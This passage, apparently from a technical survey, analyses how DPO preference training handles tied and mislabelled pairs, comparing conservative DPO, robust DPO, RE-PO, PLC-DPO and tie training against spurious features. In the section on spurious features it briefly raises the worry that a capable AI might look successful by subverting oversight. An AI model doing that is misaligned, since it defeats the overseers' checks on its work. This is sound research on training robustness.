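This equals 0.5 for a tied pair (p = 0.5), however reliable the annotator is. It also equals 0.5 for every pair labelled by an annotator with η = 0.5, so even unlimited votes from that annotator would not show whether a pair was tied.

Errors are usually rarer than that, and repeated votes can then help distinguish tied pairs from wrongly labelled ones. If 10% of labels are wrong, nine independent votes on a clear pair will split 9–0 or 8–1 in 77% of cases, compared with only 4% for a tied pair, where each vote is a coin toss. The original scores can also help, as with the equally scored ballet answers in UltraFeedback.

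When a developer has to rely on what many pairs have in common, the evidence can be ambiguous. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the responses differ only in a spelling mistake, and that 60% of the labels favour the correct spelling. Every judge may prefer correct spelling and 40% of the labels may be wrong, in which case the ideal margin is unlimited for every pair. Or 200 pairs may have correct labels and the other 800 may be ties with random winners, in which case the ideal margin is zero for those 800. Or judges may favour correct spelling only 60% of the time, in which case the ideal margin is 0.41 for every pair.

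### One error rate for every pair

Mitchell's conservative DPO assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε, so it uses the weighted loss with a label of 1 − ε for every recorded winner. Because −log σ(−d) equals −log σ(d) + d, the loss simplifies to

conservative loss = −log σ(d) + εd.

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) prove in *Would I Lie To You?* that, for a loss of the same form, the margin converges to ln((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 0.1 this is ln 9, or about 2.20. This target is the same for every pair, whether its label is right, wrong or arbitrary.

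*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) argues that the conservative DPO loss is biased, because its average over noisy labels differs from the DPO loss on correct ones. Suppose many similar pairs have an obvious winner and 10% of their labels are wrong. Ordinary DPO would already settle at a margin of 2.20, since 90% of the labels favour the better response. Conservative DPO allows for the same errors a second time, which lowers the average label from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and the ideal margin to 1.52.

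Their robust DPO subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

robust loss = [ −(1 − ε) log σ(d) + ε log σ(−d) ] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why this removes the bias, let A be the DPO loss when the label names the true winner and B the loss when it names the loser. At ε = 0.1, a correct label contributes (0.9A − 0.1B)/0.8 and a wrong one contributes (0.9B − 0.1A)/0.8. Weighting these by their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, cancels the B terms and leaves A.

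Robust DPO's correction for wrong labels makes arbitrary labels on tied pairs more harmful. It raises the constant push toward the labelled winner from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − 2ε), whereas conservative DPO reduces it to 0.5 − ε. The last column below uses Chowdhury and colleagues' result that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO with error-free labels.

| Assumed error rate ε | Constant push on a tie, conservative DPO | Constant push on a tie, robust DPO | Data needed by robust DPO |
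|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 1.6× |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 25× |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 25 | 2,500× |
| 0.5 | 0 | undefined | no amount is enough |

A tie whose winner was picked at random belongs in the last row. In that row, conservative DPO becomes the balanced loss, which suits a tie. Robust DPO is designed to recover the true winner, which a tie doesn't have, and its loss divides by zero.

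Both methods use one error rate for the whole dataset. Suppose 80% of the pairs are clear and 5% of their labels are wrong, while the other 20% are ties with randomly chosen winners, equivalent to a 50% error rate. The average rate is 14%, and conservative DPO with ε = 0.14 gives every pair a target of 1.82. Separate rates would give the clear pairs a target of 2.94 and the ties a target of zero.

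The main experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues tests only wrong labels. They generated film reviews, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which removed the near-ties. They then reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Robust DPO also did best on Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true error rate is unknown and Liu, Ge and Zhu suspected many hidden ties. But for that data Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 because it suited robust DPO, then used the same value for conservative DPO.

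### A separate estimate for each label

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each individual label is correct. Their method, which they apply to DPO and three other losses, combines the policy's own view of the pair with the annotator's reliability η. In the DPO version, the probability is

w = σ(d)η / [ σ(d)η + σ(−d)(1 − η) ].

RE-PO trains on each pair with w as its fractional label, then moves the annotator's η toward the average w of their labels. With η = 0.9, w is 0.9 at d = 0 and falls to 0.14 at d = −4, where the policy strongly disagrees with the label.

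In the DPO version of RE-PO, a low w doesn't reverse the direction of training, although Cao and colleagues say it does. The gradient is σ(d) − w, and w is larger than σ(d) at every margin as long as η is above 0.5. At d = −4 the gradient is −0.12, compared with −0.98 in ordinary DPO, so the suspicious label has little effect but still pushes training slightly toward the recorded winner.

RE-PO has only two states for a label, right and wrong, so a tie must count as one or the other. This weakens the pull back toward a margin of zero that random winners would otherwise provide. If a group of similar ties has drifted to a margin of 5, ordinary DPO pulls it back with an average gradient of 0.493. With η = 0.9, RE-PO's average gradient is only 0.022, because it treats the labels that oppose the policy as errors.

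Ties can also distort the estimates of reliability. Cao and colleagues prove that η converges to its true value if the policy's probabilities are perfectly calibrated and not all equal to 0.5. With a calibrated policy, ties provide no information about an annotator, since w equals the current η. If the policy has large margins on tied pairs, about half the random winners will contradict its preferences, and an annotator who happened to receive many close pairs will appear unreliable.

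On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. The largest gain over DPO, from 28.5% to 35.5%, came from training Mistral on responses to UltraFeedback prompts, with all labels treated as one annotator's and η started at 0.9. Three other starting values gave 30.9% to 31.4%, less than half the gain. None of these experiments measured RE-PO's effect on tied pairs.

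### A third state for ties

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add the missing state. Their method, Posterior Label Correction DPO, allows each recorded label to be "clean" (correct), "flip" (reversed) or "tie" (too weak to support either direction). Each training step works as follows:

1. Calculate the margin d of the recorded winner over the recorded loser.
2. Standardise it as z = (d − μ)/s, where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of recent margins.
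3. Give the clean state a score of z/0.55, the flip state −z/0.55 and the tie state −|z|/1.15, add a constant to each for its starting weight, and convert the scores into three weights that sum to one.
4. Average three losses using these weights: −log σ(d) for clean, −log σ(−d) for flip and log(1 + e^|d|) for tie.
5. Blend the result with the ordinary DPO loss, using more of the correction when one state clearly dominates.

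The first 7% of training uses only ordinary DPO. Cho and colleagues use the weights to guide the update and don't claim that the weights are calibrated probabilities.

The tie loss, log(1 + e^|d|), equals the flip loss when d is positive and the clean loss when d is negative. The weighted average in step 4 is therefore the ordinary weighted loss with a label that depends on the margin. That label is the clean weight when the margin is positive and the sum of the clean and tie weights when it is negative. The tie state softens a label or helps return a negative margin to zero, but the other two states could do the same with different weights.

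This may explain why the tie state matters so little in the ablation, where Cho and colleagues removed one component at a time. The average win rate over four benchmarks was 59.0% for the full method, 57.6% without the tie state and 51.6% without the flip state.

Standardising the margin creates another difficulty. If the running mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 2, a pair at d = 0 has z = −1. With equal starting weights, the formulas give it a flip weight of 91% and a tie weight of 6%. The pair is exactly where a tie should be, yet the method would push it toward the recorded loser. (Cho and colleagues omit the actual starting weights from their list of settings. Weights that favour the clean state would make this less extreme.)

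### Results and tests on ties

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with DPO on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, using a reward model as the judge. PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO trained on the same data was 60.5%. The next best method, which they call rDPO, averaged 55.5%. They attribute rDPO to a paper on response length, so this result may not apply to the robust DPO of Chowdhury and colleagues. RE-PO averaged 49.2%, although its developers report gains.

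PLC-DPO's advantage varied by dataset. It averaged 60.7% on UltraFeedback and 74.3% on HH-Golden, a dialogue dataset, but only 50.6% and 50.2% on two others that Cho and colleagues describe as comparatively clean. On UltraFeedback, ROPO, another noise-tolerant method, was close behind at 59.6%.

The tie state was tested on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, ranked by the gap between their original scores. The 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps had higher tie weights and smaller margins than the 20% with the largest. These two findings are not independent, because the tie weight depends on the margin. The test shows that the policy's margins partly track the score gaps, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the method can tell a tie from a pair the policy hasn't learned.

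In the more direct test, Cho and colleagues replaced 5% to 30% of the UltraFeedback training pairs with pairs of equally scored responses, placed in random order within each pair. They then trained DPO, RE-PO and PLC-DPO on each version of the data. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the same data, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Injected ties | RE-PO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.8% | 58.3% |
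| 5% | 45.1% | 60.7% |
| 10% | 44.9% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 51.3% | 64.4% |
| 30% | 51.6% | 68.5% |

PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grows from 8.3 to 18.5 points as ties increase, with a small dip at 10%. This is good evidence that it tolerates hidden ties better than either alternative. But DPO's responses may get worse as ties increase, so the rising win rate doesn't show that PLC-DPO's responses improved or even stayed as good. Cho and colleagues knew which pairs they had injected, but they report no DPO run with those pairs dropped or labelled 0.5. Such a run would show how much of the possible gain PLC-DPO recovers without knowing which pairs were injected. They also don't report this test for PLC-DPO without its tie state, so the gain could come mainly from softer labels and the flip state.

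The weights separate ties from other pairs only weakly. Using a policy trained without injected ties, Cho and colleagues scored 3,567 injected equal-score pairs and 8,445 unmodified pairs. The average tie weight was 0.094 on the injected pairs and 0.084 on the unmodified ones, with an AUROC of 0.619. The flip weight detected the ties slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.659, as one might expect if standardisation makes small margins look like reversals. On MultiPref, the average tie weight rose from 0.081 for unanimous pairs to 0.090 for divided ones and 0.100 for those that most often received a tie verdict. These averages are in the expected order, but the differences are too small to classify individual pairs.

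### Hard pairs that look like ties

A margin near zero can mean that two responses are equally good or that the policy hasn't yet learned to distinguish them. Suppose one of two proofs contains a subtle but fatal error, and an expert has correctly labelled the other as the winner. If few other pairs train the policy to detect such errors, the margin will stay close to zero. Ordinary DPO would still strongly favour the correct proof in its updates, while a label of 0.5 would have almost no effect.

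Treating the hard pair as a tie removes the training signal the policy most needs, and because the margin then stays near zero, the pair still looks like a tie. Treating it as wrongly labelled, as PLC-DPO may do once the average margin has risen, is worse because the policy then learns to prefer the flawed proof. Training on a real tie as if it had a clear winner often does less harm, since the effects of arbitrary labels partly cancel out, whereas the hard pairs mistaken for ties may all teach the same skill.

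Cho and colleagues recognise the danger of self-confirmation. Their warm-up and blending keep corrections small at first, so the first fifth of training accounts for only 1.9% of the total correction. With 20% of the labels reversed, the average flip weight was 0.47 on the reversed pairs and 0.20 on the others. On unmodified data, high flip weights predicted disagreement between the label and a separate reward model, with an AUROC of 0.779. That reward model is also the judge in their main experiments, so it can't independently check both the corrections and the resulting text.

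Another test of PLC-DPO is less reassuring. When 5% of the labels were reversed, all on what the paper calls hard pairs, the average flip weight was 0.07 on the reversed pairs and 0.28 on the rest, so PLC-DPO treated the wrong labels as more reliable than the others. The reversed pairs received the higher average only when the share of reversed labels reached 30%.

A developer can reduce this risk by using the policy's margin to choose which pairs to check, but not to label them. New votes from competent judges can then separate most ties from pairs that have a clear winner but the wrong label.

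## Adding tied pairs to weaken reliance on irrelevant features

A developer who knows that two responses are equally good can use the pair to correct what the policy learns from pairs with a clear preference. If one response is twice as long as the other, a reward margin of zero means the policy has learned no preference for length alone. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose adding such pairs on purpose, a method they call tie training.

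Length here is a spurious feature, a property that correlates with quality in the training data but does not determine it. A policy that relies on such a feature can do well in training and fail later. For example, safe answers in the training data may hedge more than unsafe ones. A policy that relies on hedging will then favour unsafe answers that hedge even more. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, worry most about policies that rely on apparent success. In training, the best way to look successful is usually to do good work, but a more capable system might also look successful by subverting oversight.

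### How length acquires a weight

The theory covers log-linear policies. It separates causal features, which determine a response's quality, from spurious ones, and rests on three main assumptions:

- Changing only the spurious features of a response leaves people's preferences unchanged.
- No combination of spurious features perfectly predicts a combination of causal ones.
- Reward margins stay well below 1.

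For small margins, the DPO loss on a clear pair is approximately

log 2 − d/2 + d²/8,

which equals (d − 2)²/8 plus a constant. DPO then behaves roughly like a least-squares regression that tries to give every clear pair a margin of 2.

Two features are enough to see what follows. Let the margin be

d = a × (difference in correctness) + b × (difference in length),

where each difference is the winner's value minus the loser's, scaled so that its average square is 1. Let C and L be the winner's average advantage in correctness and in length, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences. The approximate loss is lowest when

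a + ρb = 2C

ρa + b = 2L.

Solving these equations gives

b = 2(L − ρC) / (1 − ρ²)

a = 2C − ρb.

Moya and colleagues prove the result for any number of features. In their analysis, a spurious feature can gain weight because winners have more of it on average (L) or because it is correlated with a causal feature (ρ). The table shows both effects, with C fixed at 0.2.

| Length advantage L | Correlation ρ | Weight on correctness, a | Weight on length, b |
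|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

In the second row, winners are not longer than losers on average, although longer responses tend to be more correct. The policy learns to favor short responses and overweights correctness to compensate.

More pairs from the same source give a better estimate of C, L and ρ, but they don't change those values or the weights they imply. Thornley and colleagues therefore conclude that DPO puts weight on spurious features even with unlimited data and no pairs labeled in the wrong direction.

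### When the weight should be zero

That conclusion is too strong, as the third row shows. The weight on length depends on L − ρC, the part of the winners' length advantage that correctness doesn't explain. If judges follow a Bradley–Terry model based on correctness alone, winners are longer only because longer responses tend to be more correct, so L equals ρC and the weight on length is zero. The weight is also zero without the small-margin approximation, because a policy that rewards only correctness reproduces the judges' preferences exactly.

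Moya and colleagues say that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it is zero only when two terms cancel exactly. Such cases are mathematically exceptional, but under the Bradley–Terry model, from which DPO is derived, the terms always cancel when judges care only about causal features.

If the better response is always labeled the winner, the weight on correctness alone can give every clear pair a positive margin, and increasing that weight always lowers the loss. The margins eventually become too large for the approximation to hold, so the formula no longer reliably predicts where training ends.

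A lasting weight on length must therefore have another cause. Judges may prefer long responses, which violates the first assumption. The policy's estimate of correctness may also be imperfect, so that length adds information about which response will win.

Training may also stop too early. The first update changes each weight in proportion to the winner's average advantage on that feature, so in the third row the weight on length starts to grow even though its final value is zero. In a simulation of this kind by Moya and colleagues, judges followed causal features that were correlated with spurious ones. The weights on the spurious features rose above their predicted values, then drifted down, but were still too high after 15,000 steps.

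Another of their simulations is harder to interpret. They trained on up to 50,000 pairs and then reversed the sign of the spurious features. Accuracy on the reversed pairs levelled off just below chance. According to the listed settings, the labels depended only on causal features. If so, the spurious weights should have approached zero, and the reversal should have done little harm. The simulation may have linked the spurious features to the labels themselves.

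### What balanced ties change

Tie training adds pairs that are equal in their causal features but differ in spurious ones. The developer balances their labels, either by choosing each winner at random or by including both orders, and leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

For small margins, the balanced loss is approximately log 2 + d²/8, so a tie has a target margin of zero. Suppose the developer adds k ties per clear pair, and that s² is the average squared difference in length within a tie. The ties don't differ in correctness, so the first equation stays the same. The second becomes

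ρa + (1 + ks²)b = 2L,

and the weight on length becomes

b = 2(L − ρC) / (1 − ρ² + ks²).

Ties only make the denominator larger, so b always moves toward zero. In the next table, there are three ties for every seven clear pairs, and each tie has a length difference of 2.

| L | ρ | a, clear pairs only | a, with ties | b, clear pairs only | b, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
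| 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.44 | −0.27 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Adding ties shrinks only the weight on length when the two features are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the weight on correctness also changes, moving toward 0.40, the value it would have if length weren't a feature. Moya and colleagues found the same pattern with five causal and five spurious features. As they added ties, the distance between the causal weights and their ideal values fell by about 80%.

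Without correlation, the ties leave a fraction 1/(1 + ks²) of the spurious weight. In the linear experiments, s² was 5, so the formula predicts that 64% of the weight remains when ties make up 10% of the data and 32% when they make up 30%. The measured reductions followed this curve.

Adding ties helps when the relation between length and quality reverses, but slightly lowers the better response's average margin while the relation holds. In the last row, winners are longer by 0.2 on average. If they later become shorter by 0.2, the margin falls from 0.107 to zero for the policy trained only on clear pairs, and from 0.088 to 0.056 for the policy trained with ties.

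With several spurious features, the theorem needs an extra stability assumption, and it bounds an overall measure of reliance rather than each weight. Reducing one weight can increase another. Suppose winners exceed losers by 0.1 on average in both length and use of bullet points, and that these features have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with correctness. DPO gives each a weight of 0.11. Adding an equal number of tied pairs whose responses differ only in length lowers the weight on length to 0.02 but raises the weight on bullet points to 0.18. If the tied responses also differ in bullet points, independently of length, both weights fall to 0.06.

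Tie training can shrink weights on features that nobody has thought of, but only if the tied responses happen to differ in those features. This condition qualifies the claim by Thornley and colleagues that such shrinking is an important benefit. It is also why their advice to collect varied ties is sound.

### Tests on a small network and on hotel choices

A neural network doesn't keep causal and spurious features separate, so Moya and colleagues tested whether ties still help when the two are mixed. They generated items with a hidden quality, gave each item noisy causal and spurious features, and passed these features through a fixed random network to mix them. A second, small network then learned to score the items from pairwise comparisons.

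Without ties, the network chose the better item only about 25% of the time when the spurious correlation was reversed. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70% once the training set reached 32,000 pairs, and accuracy under the original correlation did not fall.

In this extreme setting, each item had ten causal features, ten spurious features, and one shortcut number that correlated with its quality much more strongly than the causal features did. The best predictor in training had to rely on the shortcut, which explains why more data of the same kind didn't help.

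The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each prompt described two hotels and asked which was better for the user. In one example, the first hotel costs $98 a night, has 2.5 stars and is 4.6 miles from the convention centre, while the second costs $300, has 4 stars and is 1.9 miles away. Price, distance, stars and amenities determined the correct answer. The descriptions also included spurious details, such as the street number, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, which had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true value in the training data.

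Moya and colleagues trained on 5,000 clear pairs, with or without about 2,100 extra ties between hotels of nearly equal value. In an informative tie, a randomly chosen hotel received the best spurious details and the other received the worst. In a non-informative tie, the spurious details followed the small remaining difference in value, so the contrast was weak. The mixed sets contained both kinds.

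| Training data | Accuracy, correlation as in training | Accuracy, correlation removed | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With non-informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With mixed ties, 10% informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With mixed ties, 25% informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

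A modest number of ties produced much of the large gain under reversal. In a separate series of runs with five random seeds, making ties 10% of the data, or about 560 pairs, raised accuracy under reversal from 64.1% to 75.5%. With 50% ties, accuracy reached 86.4%.

The models trained with ties also saw more data, which could explain some of their improvement. Thornley and colleagues reply that extra clear pairs didn't help the small network, and that informative ties did better than the same number of non-informative ones. The second point convincingly rules out extra data as the cause of the ten-point gap between those two runs, but not of the other 13 points, by which non-informative ties improved on clear pairs alone. Training Llama on 2,100 more clear pairs would show how much of that 13-point gain came from the extra data.

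The last row also doesn't fit the linear theory well. If ties only shrink the weight on the spurious details, accuracy with the correlation removed should lie between the other two figures. Instead it is the lowest of the three, by a larger margin than chance would usually produce with 2,000 test pairs. The ties clearly made the model more robust, but seem to have done so partly through an effect that the two-weight theory leaves out.

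Every prompt in this test has the same form and asks for a choice between two options. Thornley and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to try larger models and real data, and to test whether ties reduce known faults such as long-windedness and flattery.

### Choosing which ties to add

A tie whose margin is already zero has no gradient under the balanced loss. *Selective Tie Learning*, which builds on these results, therefore examines which ties a developer should add when they can't all be included. Moya, Matlia and colleagues first train a policy on the clear pairs alone and use it to rank a pool of candidate ties. They make each candidate by altering the spurious features of a preferred response while leaving its causal features roughly unchanged.

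A more exact ranking orders ties by their estimated influence, meaning how much a small added weight on a tie would reduce the policy's reliance on spurious features. Influence is the product of two factors. The first, tanh(m/2), gives the strength of the tie's push on the policy, where m is the tie's margin under the trained policy. The second measures whether that push points in a useful direction after DPO has readjusted the causal weights. The second factor can have the wrong sign, so some ties increase the reliance they are meant to reduce.

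To estimate influence, the developer needs a gradient for every tie, an approximation of the loss's curvature, and a separate set of ties on which to measure reliance. The cheaper ranking uses only the absolute margin |m|, which requires nothing more than the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to the two responses. Moya, Matlia and colleagues prove that, if the feature differences in the pool follow a certain normal distribution, a tie's expected influence is proportional to

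m × tanh(m/2).

A tie with a margin of 2 should then have about 76 times the effect of one with a margin of 0.2. They report that choosing ties by either ranking took fewer pairs to match the benefit of choosing them at random, in log-linear policies, small networks and language models.

The guarantees hold only for small changes. When two ties differ in the same way, training on one also reduces the margin of the other, so a list of the highest-ranked ties may contain many near-duplicates.

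Ranking by absolute margin is also risky if some of the candidates aren't really ties. For example, an edit meant to shorten a response might also remove a necessary step from its argument. A good policy will give that pair a large margin because of the missing step, which puts the pair near the top of the list. Balanced labels would then train the policy to ignore the missing step. A developer should therefore check the highest-ranked pairs by hand before using them.

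### Slight preferences and labels against a feature

Thornley and colleagues argue for treating two nearly equal responses as a tie rather than working out which is slightly better and using the pair as a clear one. They say the winners of such clear pairs would still tend to have slightly more of the spurious feature, whereas balanced labels remove that tendency automatically. A pair also provides less information about quality as its two responses approach equality. And a judge who has to separate near-equals is especially likely to be swayed by length, in which case the extra labels would make the problem worse.

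The argument is strongest for pairs that are almost exactly equal. When a competent judge can see a real difference, a balanced label discards that information.

A second alternative is to choose pairs in which the better response has less of the unwanted feature. Thornley and colleagues call these aimed preferences. Style-Debiased DPO, a method from September 2026, does something similar with ties by labelling the response with less of the unwanted style as the winner. Fixing the winner this way adds a constant 0.5 to the push that balanced labels give toward that response. For example, if the unwanted feature is length and the longer response has a margin of 2, the push toward the shorter one is 0.88 rather than 0.38.

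Thornley and colleagues say that balanced ties nearly match aimed preferences when the spurious weight is large. That is true only if each tie enters the data in both orders at full weight, and so counts as two entries. Per entry, the gap between the two stays at one half, however large the margin.

The better argument for balanced ties is that they stop pushing on the margin once it reaches zero, while labels that favor the shorter response keep pushing and can leave the policy biased against long answers. In the last row of the two-feature example, balanced ties reduced the weight on length from 0.27 to 0.08. If the shorter response won every tie, the same formula would give about −0.61. Labeling the shorter response the winner in 56% of the ties would bring the weight to exactly zero, which balanced labels can't do. But finding that percentage requires a reliable measure of the policy's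 reliance on length, and the developer must know in advance that length is the problem.

### Neutral pairs in reward models

RRM (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to reward models. According to Moya and colleagues, RRM adds neutral pairs with fractional labels and doesn't require the developer to know which features are spurious. If the label is 0.5, the loss on a neutral pair is the balanced loss, so RRM differs from tie training mainly in how the developer obtains the pairs and which model trains on them.

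One way to produce such pairs without choosing a specific feature to vary is to take responses from other prompts. Two answers about bread dough are equally useless to someone who asked about income tax, but they may differ in length, tone and format all at once. These pairs are easy to produce, but both responses are bad, and a policy that learns to ignore length between two irrelevant answers may not ignore it between two relevant ones.

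Moya, Matlia and colleagues point out that RRM keeps many of its added pairs even after filtering, which increases the compute needed for training. They give this as one reason for selecting ties.

### Who decides that two responses are equal

All these methods depend on someone's judgment that two responses are equally good. Thornley and colleagues suggest giving annotators a tie button and using the pairs that companies now discard. They also suggest asking a model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then having people or another model check the result.

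One reader of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* objected that removing a correlation from the dataset seemed "somewhat like cheating", and asked how it could help when the spurious feature is looking good to a fallible judge. A defender of the post replied that tie training addresses what a policy learns from accurate judgments and doesn't make judging easier. The reader then suggested that if a quick judgment and a more careful one were both available, though imperfect, ties based on the careful one would reduce the policy's reliance on features that only the quick one favors. The defender agreed, and conceded that tie training can't take a policy beyond the best judgment available.

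The two-feature example shows what a biased judge would do. Suppose the judge treats one unit of length as worth 0.2 units of correctness. When this judge calls two responses equal, the longer one is actually a little less correct. A margin of zero on such pairs requires

b = 0.2a,

so the ties pull the policy toward the judge's own bias. In the last row, the weight on length would fall from 0.27 to 0.13 rather than to 0.08. In the third row, where it was already zero, it would rise to 0.05. Ties from a mildly biased judge can therefore still help a policy with a stronger bias, but they harm one that has none.

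### Why ties can lower ordinary scores

Adding ties to ordinary DPO slightly lowered its scores in experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues. Their results differ from these gains partly because both groups gave each tie a fixed winner, which did worse on translation tasks than labeling ties 0.5.

The tests also measured different things. Translation scores and held-out accuracy came from data much like the training data, where a spurious feature still helps predict the verdict. In the hotel experiment, the large gains appeared only after the correlation changed. Under the original correlation, informative ties made no real difference, and the mixed sets lost 1.5 to 2.9 points.

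It also matters how the tied responses differ. Moya and colleagues simulated imperfect ties with an average squared difference of 0.1 in causal features and 5 in spurious ones. The closest pair among 32 translations may differ more in causal features, since two translations can get the same score for different mistakes. If the ties in the first row of the example also differed in correctness by 1, independently of length, the weight on correctness would fall from 0.40 to 0.28. Guo and colleagues also replaced clear pairs with ties, while the hotel experiment added ties to a fixed number of clear pairs.

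Finally, the score may favour a spurious feature. In the Chinese experiment, a policy trained without ties got the highest BLEURT score, but its translations were far too long. Its higher score is therefore poor evidence that leaving out ties improved the translations.
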